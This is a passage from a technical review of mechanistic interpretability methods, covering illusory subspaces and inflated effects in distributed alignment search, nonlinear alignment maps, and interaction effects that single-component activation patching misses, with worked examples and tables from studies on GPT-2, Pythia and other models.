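The replication by Wu and colleagues supports them on this point. They trained DAS directions on single attention heads in layer 8, including the two that Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the name order, and accuracy was 0% for every head. But in a joint search, leaving out either of those two heads lowered accuracy more than leaving out any other head. A component with low accuracy on its own may therefore still play a real role in the task. Still, a researcher who required high accuracy would have rejected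 the MLP direction, so the danger depends partly on which measure researchers use.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments on factual recall is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and evaluated it on the same pair. In many layers, patching along this direction changed the answer, although patching the entire MLP had a negligible effect and removing the null part of the direction made the patch fail. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained on one pair only has to produce one fixed answer. It may not work for any other fact, and nobody following good practice would present it as a general representation of where landmarks are. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

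The indirect object experiment met this standard, so the criticism does not explain its result. The analysis of ROME is also largely unaffected, because it started from existing edits and did not depend on DAS. But the criticism weakens the factual experiments as evidence that DAS would mislead a careful researcher. Atticus Geiger, one of the main developers of DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the later conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) write that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. In the indirect object task, however, training on only two names produced no strong effects in layers where training on the full dataset had found none.

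### How common illusory subspaces are

The experiments in GPT-2 small show that a trained direction can influence the model's answer even when it lies in a component that the model does not appear to need for the task. Makelov and colleagues argue from the structure of transformers that this is probably common. They consider a case in which an early component passes a feature to a later one through the residual stream, with an unrelated MLP between them. The MLP reads the residual stream, so its hidden units will usually vary with the feature. Its output matrix can write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one that the later component reads. The MLP then meets both conditions for an illusory direction, regardless of what it normally does.

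The least certain step in the argument is that the feature remains easy to read after the MLP's nonlinear function. Makelov and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small this function largely preserves the geometry of the states in every layer but the first. Known circuits often skip several MLPs, so the conditions for such directions should be common, although they note in the conference version that this is not a proof. Wu and colleagues agree that the directions will be common and disagree only about whether to call them illusions.

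The word "illusion" seems justified in GPT-2 small when the claim is about the natural mechanism, because the intact model does not appear to pass the name order through this MLP. It does not apply to the claim that the direction can control the answer, because the direction partly does control it.

Neither side measured how often researchers have published illusory directions as genuine ones. Such errors could be rare even if almost every MLP contains an illusory direction, because to make one, a researcher would have to search inside an MLP, accept a partial effect and not notice that patching the whole MLP does nothing. Wu and colleagues searched across the layers of GPT-2 small for the name order and found it most clearly in the residual stream after layer 8, with an accuracy of about 70%. They concluded that the MLPs carry hardly any information about it. Makelov and colleagues had reached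 the same conclusion about where the model keeps it.

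## How training an intervention can inflate its result

Most of the directions in that dispute came from DAS, which finds a subspace by training it to give the result that a hypothesis predicts. A good score may therefore be partly due to the search and not only to the network. The search's contribution depends on the training objective and on how freely the method can redescribe a state before swapping part of it.

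### How distributed alignment search works

DAS tests a causal model that the researcher writes down in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), using a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. They hypothesized that a network works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

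Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, C) and the source input is (D, E, F, F). The right answer to both is "false", because only one pair matches in each. If the source's value for the left pair replaced the base's, neither pair would count as matching, and the hypothesized model would output "true", which is the counterfactual label. The test is demanding because a patch that merely caused the network to treat the base input as the source input would still produce "false".

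The researcher also chooses a layer and a number of dimensions $k$. DAS then rotates the states with an orthogonal matrix $R$, replaces the first $k$ coordinates of the base state with the source's, and rotates back:

$$\tilde h = R^\top\big((I - D_k)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D_k\,R\,h_{\text{src}}\big),$$

where $D_k$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. This is ordinary subspace patching with $P = R^\top D_k R$. What is special about DAS is how it finds $R$. It minimizes the cross-entropy loss

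$$L(R) = -\sum \log p\,(y^* \mid \tilde h),$$

where $y^*$ is the counterfactual label and the sum runs over many pairs of inputs. Gradient descent changes only $R$, and the network's own weights stay fixed. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patched runs that give the counterfactual label.

A two-unit network by Geiger and colleagues shows why the rotation matters. It takes two inputs that are 0 or 1, rotates them by 20 degrees, and answers "true" if the sum of its two units exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The input (0, 1) gives the state (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first unit's value from the state for (1, 1) into the state for (0, 1) gives a sum of 1.54, so the answer stays "false", although changing the first input to 1 should make it "true". Rotating both states back by 20 degrees makes the first coordinate equal to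 the first input. Copying that coordinate instead, then rotating forward again, gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "true".

In a small network trained on the task with two pairs, DAS reached 100% accuracy for the hypothesized model, while alignments with groups of individual neurons reached at most 73%. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. High accuracy is still a common standard of success, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes it to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis.

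In an early experiment, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found a subspace with 100% accuracy for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The model had stored the two words there, although the score alone would have suggested that it had stored the relation between them.

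### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

In CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of linguistic tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. This is surprising because patching a whole state transfers everything the network computed at that site, including whatever DAS selects, so one would expect the selected part to have at most the same effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how DAS can score higher.

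Let $\Delta = h_{\text{src}} - h_{\text{base}}$ be the difference between the two states. Let $w$ be the gradient of the logit difference, here the logit of the source's answer minus that of the base's answer, at the midpoint between the states. To first order, which means treating the later layers as linear, moving the state by a vector $v$ changes the logit difference by $w \cdot v$. Patching the whole state therefore has the effect $w \cdot \Delta$, and patching along a direction $d$ of length one has the effect

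$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

For a complete set of directions at right angles to each other, these effects add up to the effect of the whole:

$$\sum_j (w \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta.$$

So one part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the remaining parts together push the output back towards the base's answer.

If a state has two units, with $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, then only the first unit differs between the two runs, but the output depends on both. The most effective direction is halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$, 22.5 degrees from each.

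| What is patched | Change in the state | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The first unit | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The most effective direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The direction at right angles to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The first unit carries all the difference between the inputs, and patching it gives exactly 1. The most effective direction isolates that difference no better, but it gives more because it also changes the second unit, which has the same value in both runs. If the output responds only to the second unit, so that $w = (0, 1)$, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the diagonal still changes the logit difference by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this illusion.

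In practice a single direction has to serve many pairs of inputs. Its average effect is $d^\top M d$, where

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top\big].$$

The trace of $M$, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, is the average effect of whole-state patching. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, is the largest average effect that any single direction can have. In the example, $M$ has the eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207, and its trace is 1. If $w$ and $\Delta$ are at an angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees, the best direction exceeds the whole by the factor

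$$\frac{1 + \cos\theta}{2\cos\theta},$$

which is 1.2 at 45 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees.

The training objective determines which effect a method selects from those the network and inputs make available. Cross-entropy keeps falling until the label has a probability of 1. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on the real source input, a patch that reproduces this has a loss of 0.11, but one that pushes the probability to 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. Training DAS with cross-entropy therefore favors patches that have a stronger effect on the output than the source input does.

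### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started with the final state at the last position, from which the model computes its logits. Patching the whole state there reproduces the source run's output exactly, so it has the same effect as replacing the entire input. They call this effect $T$. Intervening on a single direction trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than $T$ in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model.

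They then trained from the same starting directions with other objectives. With a squared error that penalized any departure from $T$, the median result was within 3.0% of $T$. They also tried CDAS, a variant of DAS that Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026 because they thought maximizing a probability encourages overfitting. CDAS also swaps a subspace, but trains it to make the patched run's probabilities for all possible next tokens resemble those of the source run. Its median effect was 0.91 to 1.06 times $T$, although individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95. Since only the objective differed, this is strong evidence that the objective causes most of the excess.

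When Tanyel and Ayvaz made pairs of inputs that differ only in number, DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 cases. The excess in these cases therefore cannot be explained by a second feature that works against the first and makes the effect of the whole state unusually small. Such a feature could matter in CausalGym's pairs for number agreement, which change the noun as well as its number. On the indirect object task with two names, the excess remained on new templates in all 13 cases, so it does not come only from memorizing the training examples. Training on many examples and testing on others, as Wu and colleagues recommended in the dispute over illusory subspaces, does not prevent this problem. The excess did often disappear when the test sentences had a different grammatical construction.

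The formula with the angle also predicted the largest possible effect well, with a median error of 2.1–5.6% depending on the model. One can compute the angle before training. In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between the average difference in the states and the direction that the output responds to was 79.7 degrees, so most of the difference between two final states has no effect on which answer scores higher.

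At earlier sites, replacing one state normally has only part of the effect of replacing the input, so the right comparison is whole-state patching at the same site. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 sites in six models of up to 1 billion parameters, and DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. For example, when Qwen2.5 0.5B was given the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 had an effect of about 0.1 $T$, while patching the DAS direction there had an effect of 0.86 $T$.

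Much of this excess comes from attention. The direction at "cherished" made the last position attend more to that word, and the direction's effect fell to 0.09 $T$ when the attention weights were frozen. Across all sites, freezing the attention weights removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching. A trained direction can thus increase attention to a position that would otherwise receive little.

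CDAS helps less at these earlier sites because it still trains toward the output of the full source run, and possibly no single site is responsible for that output. At 4,630 sites, whole-state patching had no clear positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. CDAS had a clearly larger effect than whole-state patching at 3,720 of these sites, and cross-entropy DAS did at 4,300. These effects were usually small, with a median of 0.04 $T$ for cross-entropy DAS. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used squared error to train toward the effect of whole-state patching at each site, the trained directions produced effects close to that target. This is nearly what one would expect from the training objective. It confirms that the size of a learned effect follows the target, but it does not show that the resulting direction is the one the network uses.

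### Published scores and a reporting check

CausalGym ranks DAS first among the methods it compares. In its published scores, DAS scores higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size. Four methods that choose a direction without running the intervention, such as taking the difference between two average states, score higher than whole-state patching in only 92 of 1,044 comparisons. An error in the released code affected 19 of the 29 tasks and lowered the scores of some of these simpler methods. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected it, DAS still scored higher than whole-state patching on those tasks. They conclude that DAS's lead reflects an objective that rewards large effects, and that the lead does not by itself show that DAS locates concepts more accurately.

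As a control, CausalGym subtracts a method's score on a task with arbitrary labels from its score on the real task. By this measure, DAS did no better than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of nine model sizes. The benchmark's findings about models are better supported than its ranking of methods. For example, the path it traced through the network for words such as "any", which need a word such as "no" before them, also appears with whole-state patching.

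Some published results above 100% may be due to chance. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that a trained sentiment direction produced 109.8% of the possible effect, at a site where patching the whole state produces exactly 100%. A repetition with their code gave 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85% to 137%, which includes 100%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

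1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, either alone or as an addition to patching one other part of the sentence, whichever is larger.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this, and do not count any excess as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If whole-state patching has no positive effect, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

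They also advise freezing attention in every case. Here are their results for the movie review, as multiples of $T$.

| Site | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Final state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 0.006 |

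The whole-state effects suggest that "sweet" in layer 8 matters more than "cherished" in layer 10, but the DAS column alone would suggest the opposite.

The theory behind the check is a first-order approximation. It is accurate at the final state, where the trace of $M$ was typically within 4% of $T$. The main exception was Gemma 2 9B, which passes its logits through a nonlinear function that limits their size. The approximation is much less accurate at earlier sites, and DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 of them, mostly through attention. The check compares two measured effects, so it does not depend on the approximation.

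The test can still miss a contribution that arises only from three or more parts of a sentence together. It also measures the size of an effect, not whether the patched direction is the right one. In Makelov and colleagues' network with three hidden units, patching the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as patching all three units, so its ratio is 1 and it would pass.

The comparison also makes sense only if the counterfactual label is the source's own answer. For (A, A, B, C) and (D, E, F, F), patching the whole state gives "false" where the hypothesis predicts "true", so a learned subspace should do better than the whole state. The check therefore can't be used on the pairs that test a hypothesis most severely.

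### Aligning any algorithm with any network

DAS rotates a state before it swaps coordinates, but one could use any invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, in place of the rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network, under five assumptions:

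- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs lead to different states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can work like a lookup table. Each state identifies its input, so the combination of swapped parts identifies both the base and source inputs. The inverse map can then send each combination to a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The map then contains the algorithm, whether or not the network does.

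Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such maps, using invertible neural networks, on the indirect object task. The algorithm they tested had one variable, the order in which the names appear. In Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, the trained maps reached 100% accuracy even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training.

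Flexible maps also changed where a network appeared to represent something. In the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps became much less accurate in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer stores the two comparisons there in a simple form. Nonlinear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer, but this accuracy doesn't show whether the third layer still contains the comparisons in a nonlinear form or the map works them out itself.

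An alignment that is perfect in principle is not always easy to find or useful in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that a map had low accuracy on names absent from its training data, and they describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. In the task with pairs, accuracy for the algorithm that stores only the first object stayed near chance even with nonlinear maps, perhaps because the maps were too small. The other two algorithms aligned almost perfectly. The difficulty of learning the maps therefore applies only to the first-object algorithm, though *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats it as a general finding.

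### What a restriction to linear maps assumes

Allowing only linear maps reduces this inflation but does not fully prevent it. A rotation cannot store a lookup table, and in the experiments on Pythia, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own ability. But if a random network has enough directions to choose from, some will have the desired effect. When Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on an untrained network with 16 input dimensions, accuracy stayed at chance with small hidden layers but rose once the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input.

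Restricting the map also assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a reason to expect this, since later layers can easily use information in that form. Its survey of the evidence found no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. They store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. But most studies of language models look only for linear structure, so the lack of counterexamples is weaker evidence than it seems. A linear method that finds nothing may have missed a variable stored nonlinearly.

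*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that, with unrestricted maps, every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map does give control over the output. It argues that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, and that a contrived map is unlikely to help with prediction. The failure on new names supports this argument. But testing on new inputs does not catch every inflated result, because the excess effects of DAS persisted on new templates.

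Even a linear map can connect features that the network keeps separate. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested the deliberately absurd hypothesis that Pythia-1B uses the subject's gender to determine the verb's number, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". They found a linear map with which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb as the hypothesis predicted. The model has one direction that separates male from female subjects and another that controls the verb's number, and the map connected the two.

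A general linear map can do this more easily than a rotation. When it swaps one coordinate, the result is

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{base}} + \big(b \cdot (h_{\text{src}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,a, \qquad a \cdot b = 1.$$

The method measures the difference between the states along $b$ and adds it along $a$. A rotation requires $a = b$, which limits the change along the number direction to at most half the difference in gender. Without that requirement, the change can be arbitrarily large. Let $g$ be the gender direction and $s$ the number direction, both of length one and at right angles. Then $b = g$ and $a = g + cs$ satisfy the condition for any $c$, and a larger $c$ gives a larger change along $s$. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever the inputs form two sufficiently tight and well-separated groups along the first direction. They also prove a similar result for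 rotations under stricter conditions. The model regularly uses the number direction, unlike the hidden pathways in earlier examples, so the patched state need not look unusual.

The hypothesis about gender is implausible, but the same thing can happen with a plausible one. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one. If a model does the same, patching in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier attempts to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B with rotations had failed. Sutter, Yao and colleagues succeeded with a rotation followed by a general linear map on just two coordinates. Two of their other results cast doubt on the explanation that the model carries a one and rotations are too restrictive to reveal it. When they removed those two dimensions, accuracy on addition was still 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model. They could also link the same carry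 information to changes in the answer other than ten. The first result is weaker evidence, because other components may have compensated and the model could still represent the carry elsewhere. The second is harder to reconcile with a genuine carry variable.

Whole-state patching should show that the link between gender and number is false, since the model prefers a singular verb after both "the man" and "the woman". It cannot settle the carry case, because patching in the full state from 18 + 11 should produce the answer 29, not 81.

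## Why changing one component at a time misses joint effects

Patching a whole component avoids the search for a direction and the errors that come with it. But most studies patch components one at a time and treat each result as that component's contribution. A component's effect can depend on the activations of the other components, and then no single number describes it.

### Two toy circuits

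Suppose that components A and B each output 1 on the original input and 0 on a corrupted one, and that a third component, C, combines them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives a formula by which a network could compute "A or B":

$$C = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A - B).$$

Similarly, $\mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$ computes "A and B". Both circuits output 1 on the original input and 0 on the corrupted one. A researcher can ablate a component by putting its corrupted value into the original run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, or restore it by putting its original value into the corrupted run, which they call denoising. The table shows how much C changes in each case and includes a circuit that averages A and B for comparison.

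| Intervention | A or B | A and B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating A alone, or B alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ablating both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Restoring A alone, or B alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restoring both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating one component at a time misses both inputs of an "or" circuit, and restoring one at a time misses both inputs of an "and" circuit. In both circuits, the single effects add up to 0 or 2 while the joint effect is 1, so neither experiment measures a component's share of the result. The two experiments agree only in the averaging circuit, which is also the only one where the single effects add up to the joint effect.

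Automated searches can also miss joint effects. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that three search methods each failed to find both attention heads of an "or" circuit in a one-layer transformer. A search that deletes connections one by one will drop the first head, because the second is enough, and then has to keep the second.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 small for the connections involved in the indirect object task, once by ablation and once by restoration. They classified a connection as "and" if only the ablation search found it, as "or" if only the restoration search did, and as additive if both did. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one in the "and" group, but much more in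 the additive group. Removing a single "or" connection did little damage, but this is almost guaranteed, since a connection only enters that group if the ablation search missed it.

The "or" connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, and the "and" connections typically came from heads with different functions, which makes the classification more believable. However, the number of connections of each kind depended heavily on the search method, so we can learn little about the model from these counts. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit found by combining both experiments reproduces the model's output no better than an ordinary circuit, although removing it from the model does more damage.

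### The interaction term

Real components take more than two values, and their effects are seldom all or nothing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore use a continuous measure from causal mediation analysis. Let $a$ be the original input, $a'$ the corrupted one, and $Y$ the measured output, such as the logit difference. $M(a)$ is the output of a component on $a$, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the result of running the model on $a$ with that component patched from $a'$. Ablation then measures the natural indirect effect,

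$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')),$$

and restoration measures the pure indirect effect,

$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

The difference between them is the interaction:

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

For A in the "or" circuit, the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. In the "and" circuit it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. A negative value means that the component has less effect when the rest of the model is processing the original input, and a positive value means that it has more. (Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, used the name for what is here the pure indirect effect, so the terms differ between papers.)

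The total effect of changing the input is the sum of the pure indirect effect (from changing only the component), the effect of changing everything else while the component keeps its corrupted value, and an interaction that arises only when both change. An ablation estimate of the component's effect includes the whole interaction, while a restoration estimate leaves it out.

No single head or MLP layer in a transformer carries all the relevant information, so the problem can't be avoided by finding one that does. Each component only adds its output to the residual stream. Whatever was already in the stream, along with the outputs of other heads in the same layer, reaches the later layers without passing through the component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the bypass. If the component contributes $h$ and the bypass contributes $r$, the later layers compute some function $\Psi(r + h)$.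 Patching changes $h$ but not $r$. If $\Psi$ is not linear, the effect of changing $h$ generally depends on $r$.

When $\Psi$ is smooth, the interaction has an exact form:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar H\, \delta_B.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the difference in the component's output between the two runs, $\delta_B$ is the difference in the bypass, and $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the region between the four states. For example, in one dimension, let $\Psi(z) = z^2$, whose second derivative is 2, and start from $z = 0$ with $\delta_M = 1$ and $\delta_B = 2$. The definition gives $9 - 1 - 4 + 0 = 4$, and the formula gives $1 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 4$.

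The interaction therefore grows with the distance between the runs and with the curvature of the later computation. If the later layers are linear over this region, the interaction is zero however different the inputs are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the effect of distance with six heads in GPT-2 small. They moved each head's patched value gradually from its original to its corrupted value, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

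### How much the two measures disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several models by each measure and correlated the rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the two inputs differ in a single word. It was 0.603 on a test of gender bias and 0.513 on the "greater than" task, in which the model must give a war an end date later than its start date. The indirect object task with three new names gave a similar correlation of 0.509, as mentioned earlier. Larger models gave even lower correlations on the last two tasks, down to 0.15 for indirect objects in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for "greater than" in GPT-2 XL.

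A rank correlation gives every head the same weight, including the many heads whose effect is close to zero and whose order may be mostly chance. The low values could therefore exaggerate the disagreement about the heads that matter. But on the indirect object task, the two measures also disagree about the most important heads of the known circuit. These are average effects on the logit difference, with each head's rank among all 144 heads in brackets:

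| Head | Role | Ablation | Restoration | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) | Copies the answer (name mover) | 0.294 (12) | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Copies the answer (name mover) | −0.473 (142) | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | Steers the name movers | 1.214 (1) | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 1.082 (2) | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 |
| 4.11 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.451 (7) | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 |

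The published circuit has 26 heads. Keeping the 26 heads with the highest ablation scores would leave out name mover 9.6, and keeping the 26 with the highest restoration scores would leave out eight of the nine heads that help to detect the repeated name. The corrupted sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so when only the signal to avoid "John" is restored, the name movers still have no "Mary" to copy. Restoring the output of head 9.9 works much better, because that output already promotes "Mary". Ablating 9.9 has little effect, partly because other heads compensate for the loss, as in the self-repair described earlier.

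Using more similar inputs reduces the interaction but does not always improve the experiment. When the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names, the rankings nearly agree, but none of the circuit's four induction heads, including head 5.5, is in the top 26 under ablation. The swapped sentence also repeats a name, so these heads probably compute much the same thing in both runs.

Interactions are also mostly missing from the artificial models that researchers use to test circuit discovery methods. Tracr is a compiler that converts a short program into transformer weights, so the right circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such models and found no interaction above 0.00001 in 99 of them, for any component or pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of cases where patching changed the output. Tracr stores each variable in its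 own set of directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if an operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the inputs, for example by comparing two counts. A method that scores components one at a time may therefore do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

### Several components at once

Researchers use scores for single components mainly to choose sets of them. If $Y(C)$ is the output after ablating a set $C$, and $Y(\emptyset)$ the output of the intact model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

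$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \mathrm{NIE}(M) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \ge 2}} \mathrm{xINT}(T).$$

The second sum has a term for every group of two or more components in the set. For a pair, this cross-interaction is the damage from ablating both minus the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. It is 1 in the "or" circuit and −1 in the "and" circuit, the reverse of the signs for INT. A set of 26 heads contains about 67 million such groups, and none of their terms appears in any single-head score.

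For example, on the "greater than" task, ablating MLP 1 in GPT-2 small lowered the model's preference for later years by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so MLP 2 seems to overlap in function with its neighbors. An earlier study had described the early MLPs largely as a chain in which each depends on those before it, but in such a chain the joint damage would be smaller than the sum.

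On the indirect object task, ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. When the circuit was intact, ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so they helped the model. When the circuit was also ablated, ablating them raised the logit difference by 1.08, so they pushed the output towards the wrong name. A faithfulness score is calculated by ablating these 118 heads with the circuit intact, so it measures only the first effect.

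The sign of a cross-interaction is easy to misread. When two components can replace each other, each matters more once the other is gone, so ablating both does more damage than the sum of ablating each alone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found this for the name movers and their backups, where joint ablation did 1.9 times as much damage as that sum. Two other studies interpret the opposite result, a joint effect below the sum, as redundancy. In one, *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), ablating attention heads and MLP neurons together in the medical language model AlphaMed-8B had about 24% less effect than the sum. The study describes this as overlap, though it notes that the result is a single unreplicated measurement. But in ablation, the "and" circuit produces a joint effect below the sum. Redundancy produces one in restoration, where each input of an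 "or" circuit recovers the full result and both together recover no more.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) contains a more extreme case, in a network that classifies particle jets. When two heads in the first layer were set to zero separately, the damage added up to 2.244, but setting both to zero caused damage of only 0.732. The paper calls this pair strongly redundant. But at least one of the single ablations must have caused damage of 1.122 or more, so removing the other head as well undid part of it. We would expect this if the two heads' outputs normally balance each other, so that removing only one leaves the other unopposed. Interchangeable heads or an "and" circuit would not produce this effect.

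Testing every pair of components can also miss joint effects. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three components are 1, and the corrupted values are random. Restoring one or two components recovers nothing, because any remaining random value leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only restoring all three recovers the answer. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that several standard scores for pairs are exactly zero in this case.

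They also tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Measured on its own, name mover 10.0 lowered the logit difference by 0.235, but it raised the difference by 0.783 in the most favorable of the 512 combinations of the other nine heads. Because most of these combinations never occur without an intervention, the larger figure is better evidence of what the head can do than of what it normally does.

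### Mechanisms that single-site patching cannot distinguish

If an experimenter never patches two components together, different mechanisms can fit all the results equally well. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out which ones. Suppose that component A feeds component B, that the numbers $a$ and $b$ summarize their outputs, and that B responds linearly, so that $b = ma + c$. Patching A lets B recompute, which keeps the state on this line. Patching B leaves A at its original value $a_0$. Single-site patching therefore only reaches two lines, and the term

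$$g = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is zero on both. One can add any multiple of $g$ to a proposed mechanism without changing what it predicts for these experiments.

For example, let $a_0 = 1$ and $b = a$. One mechanism outputs $a + b$, and another outputs $a + b + (a - 1)(b - a)$.

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | First mechanism | Second mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set A to 3 and let B recompute | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
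| Set B to 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Set A to 3 and hold B at 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Set A to 3 and B to 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 |

Single-site patching can provide only the first three rows and other values on the same two lines. The mechanisms differ only in the last two rows.

Kadu and colleagues calculate how much single-site patching leaves undetermined when the mechanism is a polynomial of degree three or less. With two components, the space of such polynomials has 10 dimensions, one per coefficient. Patching one component alone tests the polynomial along a line, where it reduces to a cubic in one variable with 4 coefficients. The two lines share a point, so the experiments fix 7 dimensions and leave 3 (30%) undetermined. With five components, they fix 16 of 56 dimensions and leave 71.4% undetermined. Jointly patching the components in every combination of at least four values each would fix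 all the dimensions.

These percentages are shares of dimensions, not probabilities that a real network's mechanism lies in the undetermined part. They also hold only for linear connections. If A's output passes through a normalization step before reaching B, only terms of degree five or higher can go unnoticed. If it passes through a softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, no polynomial term can go unnoticed, at least in the idealized cases that Kadu and colleagues analyze.

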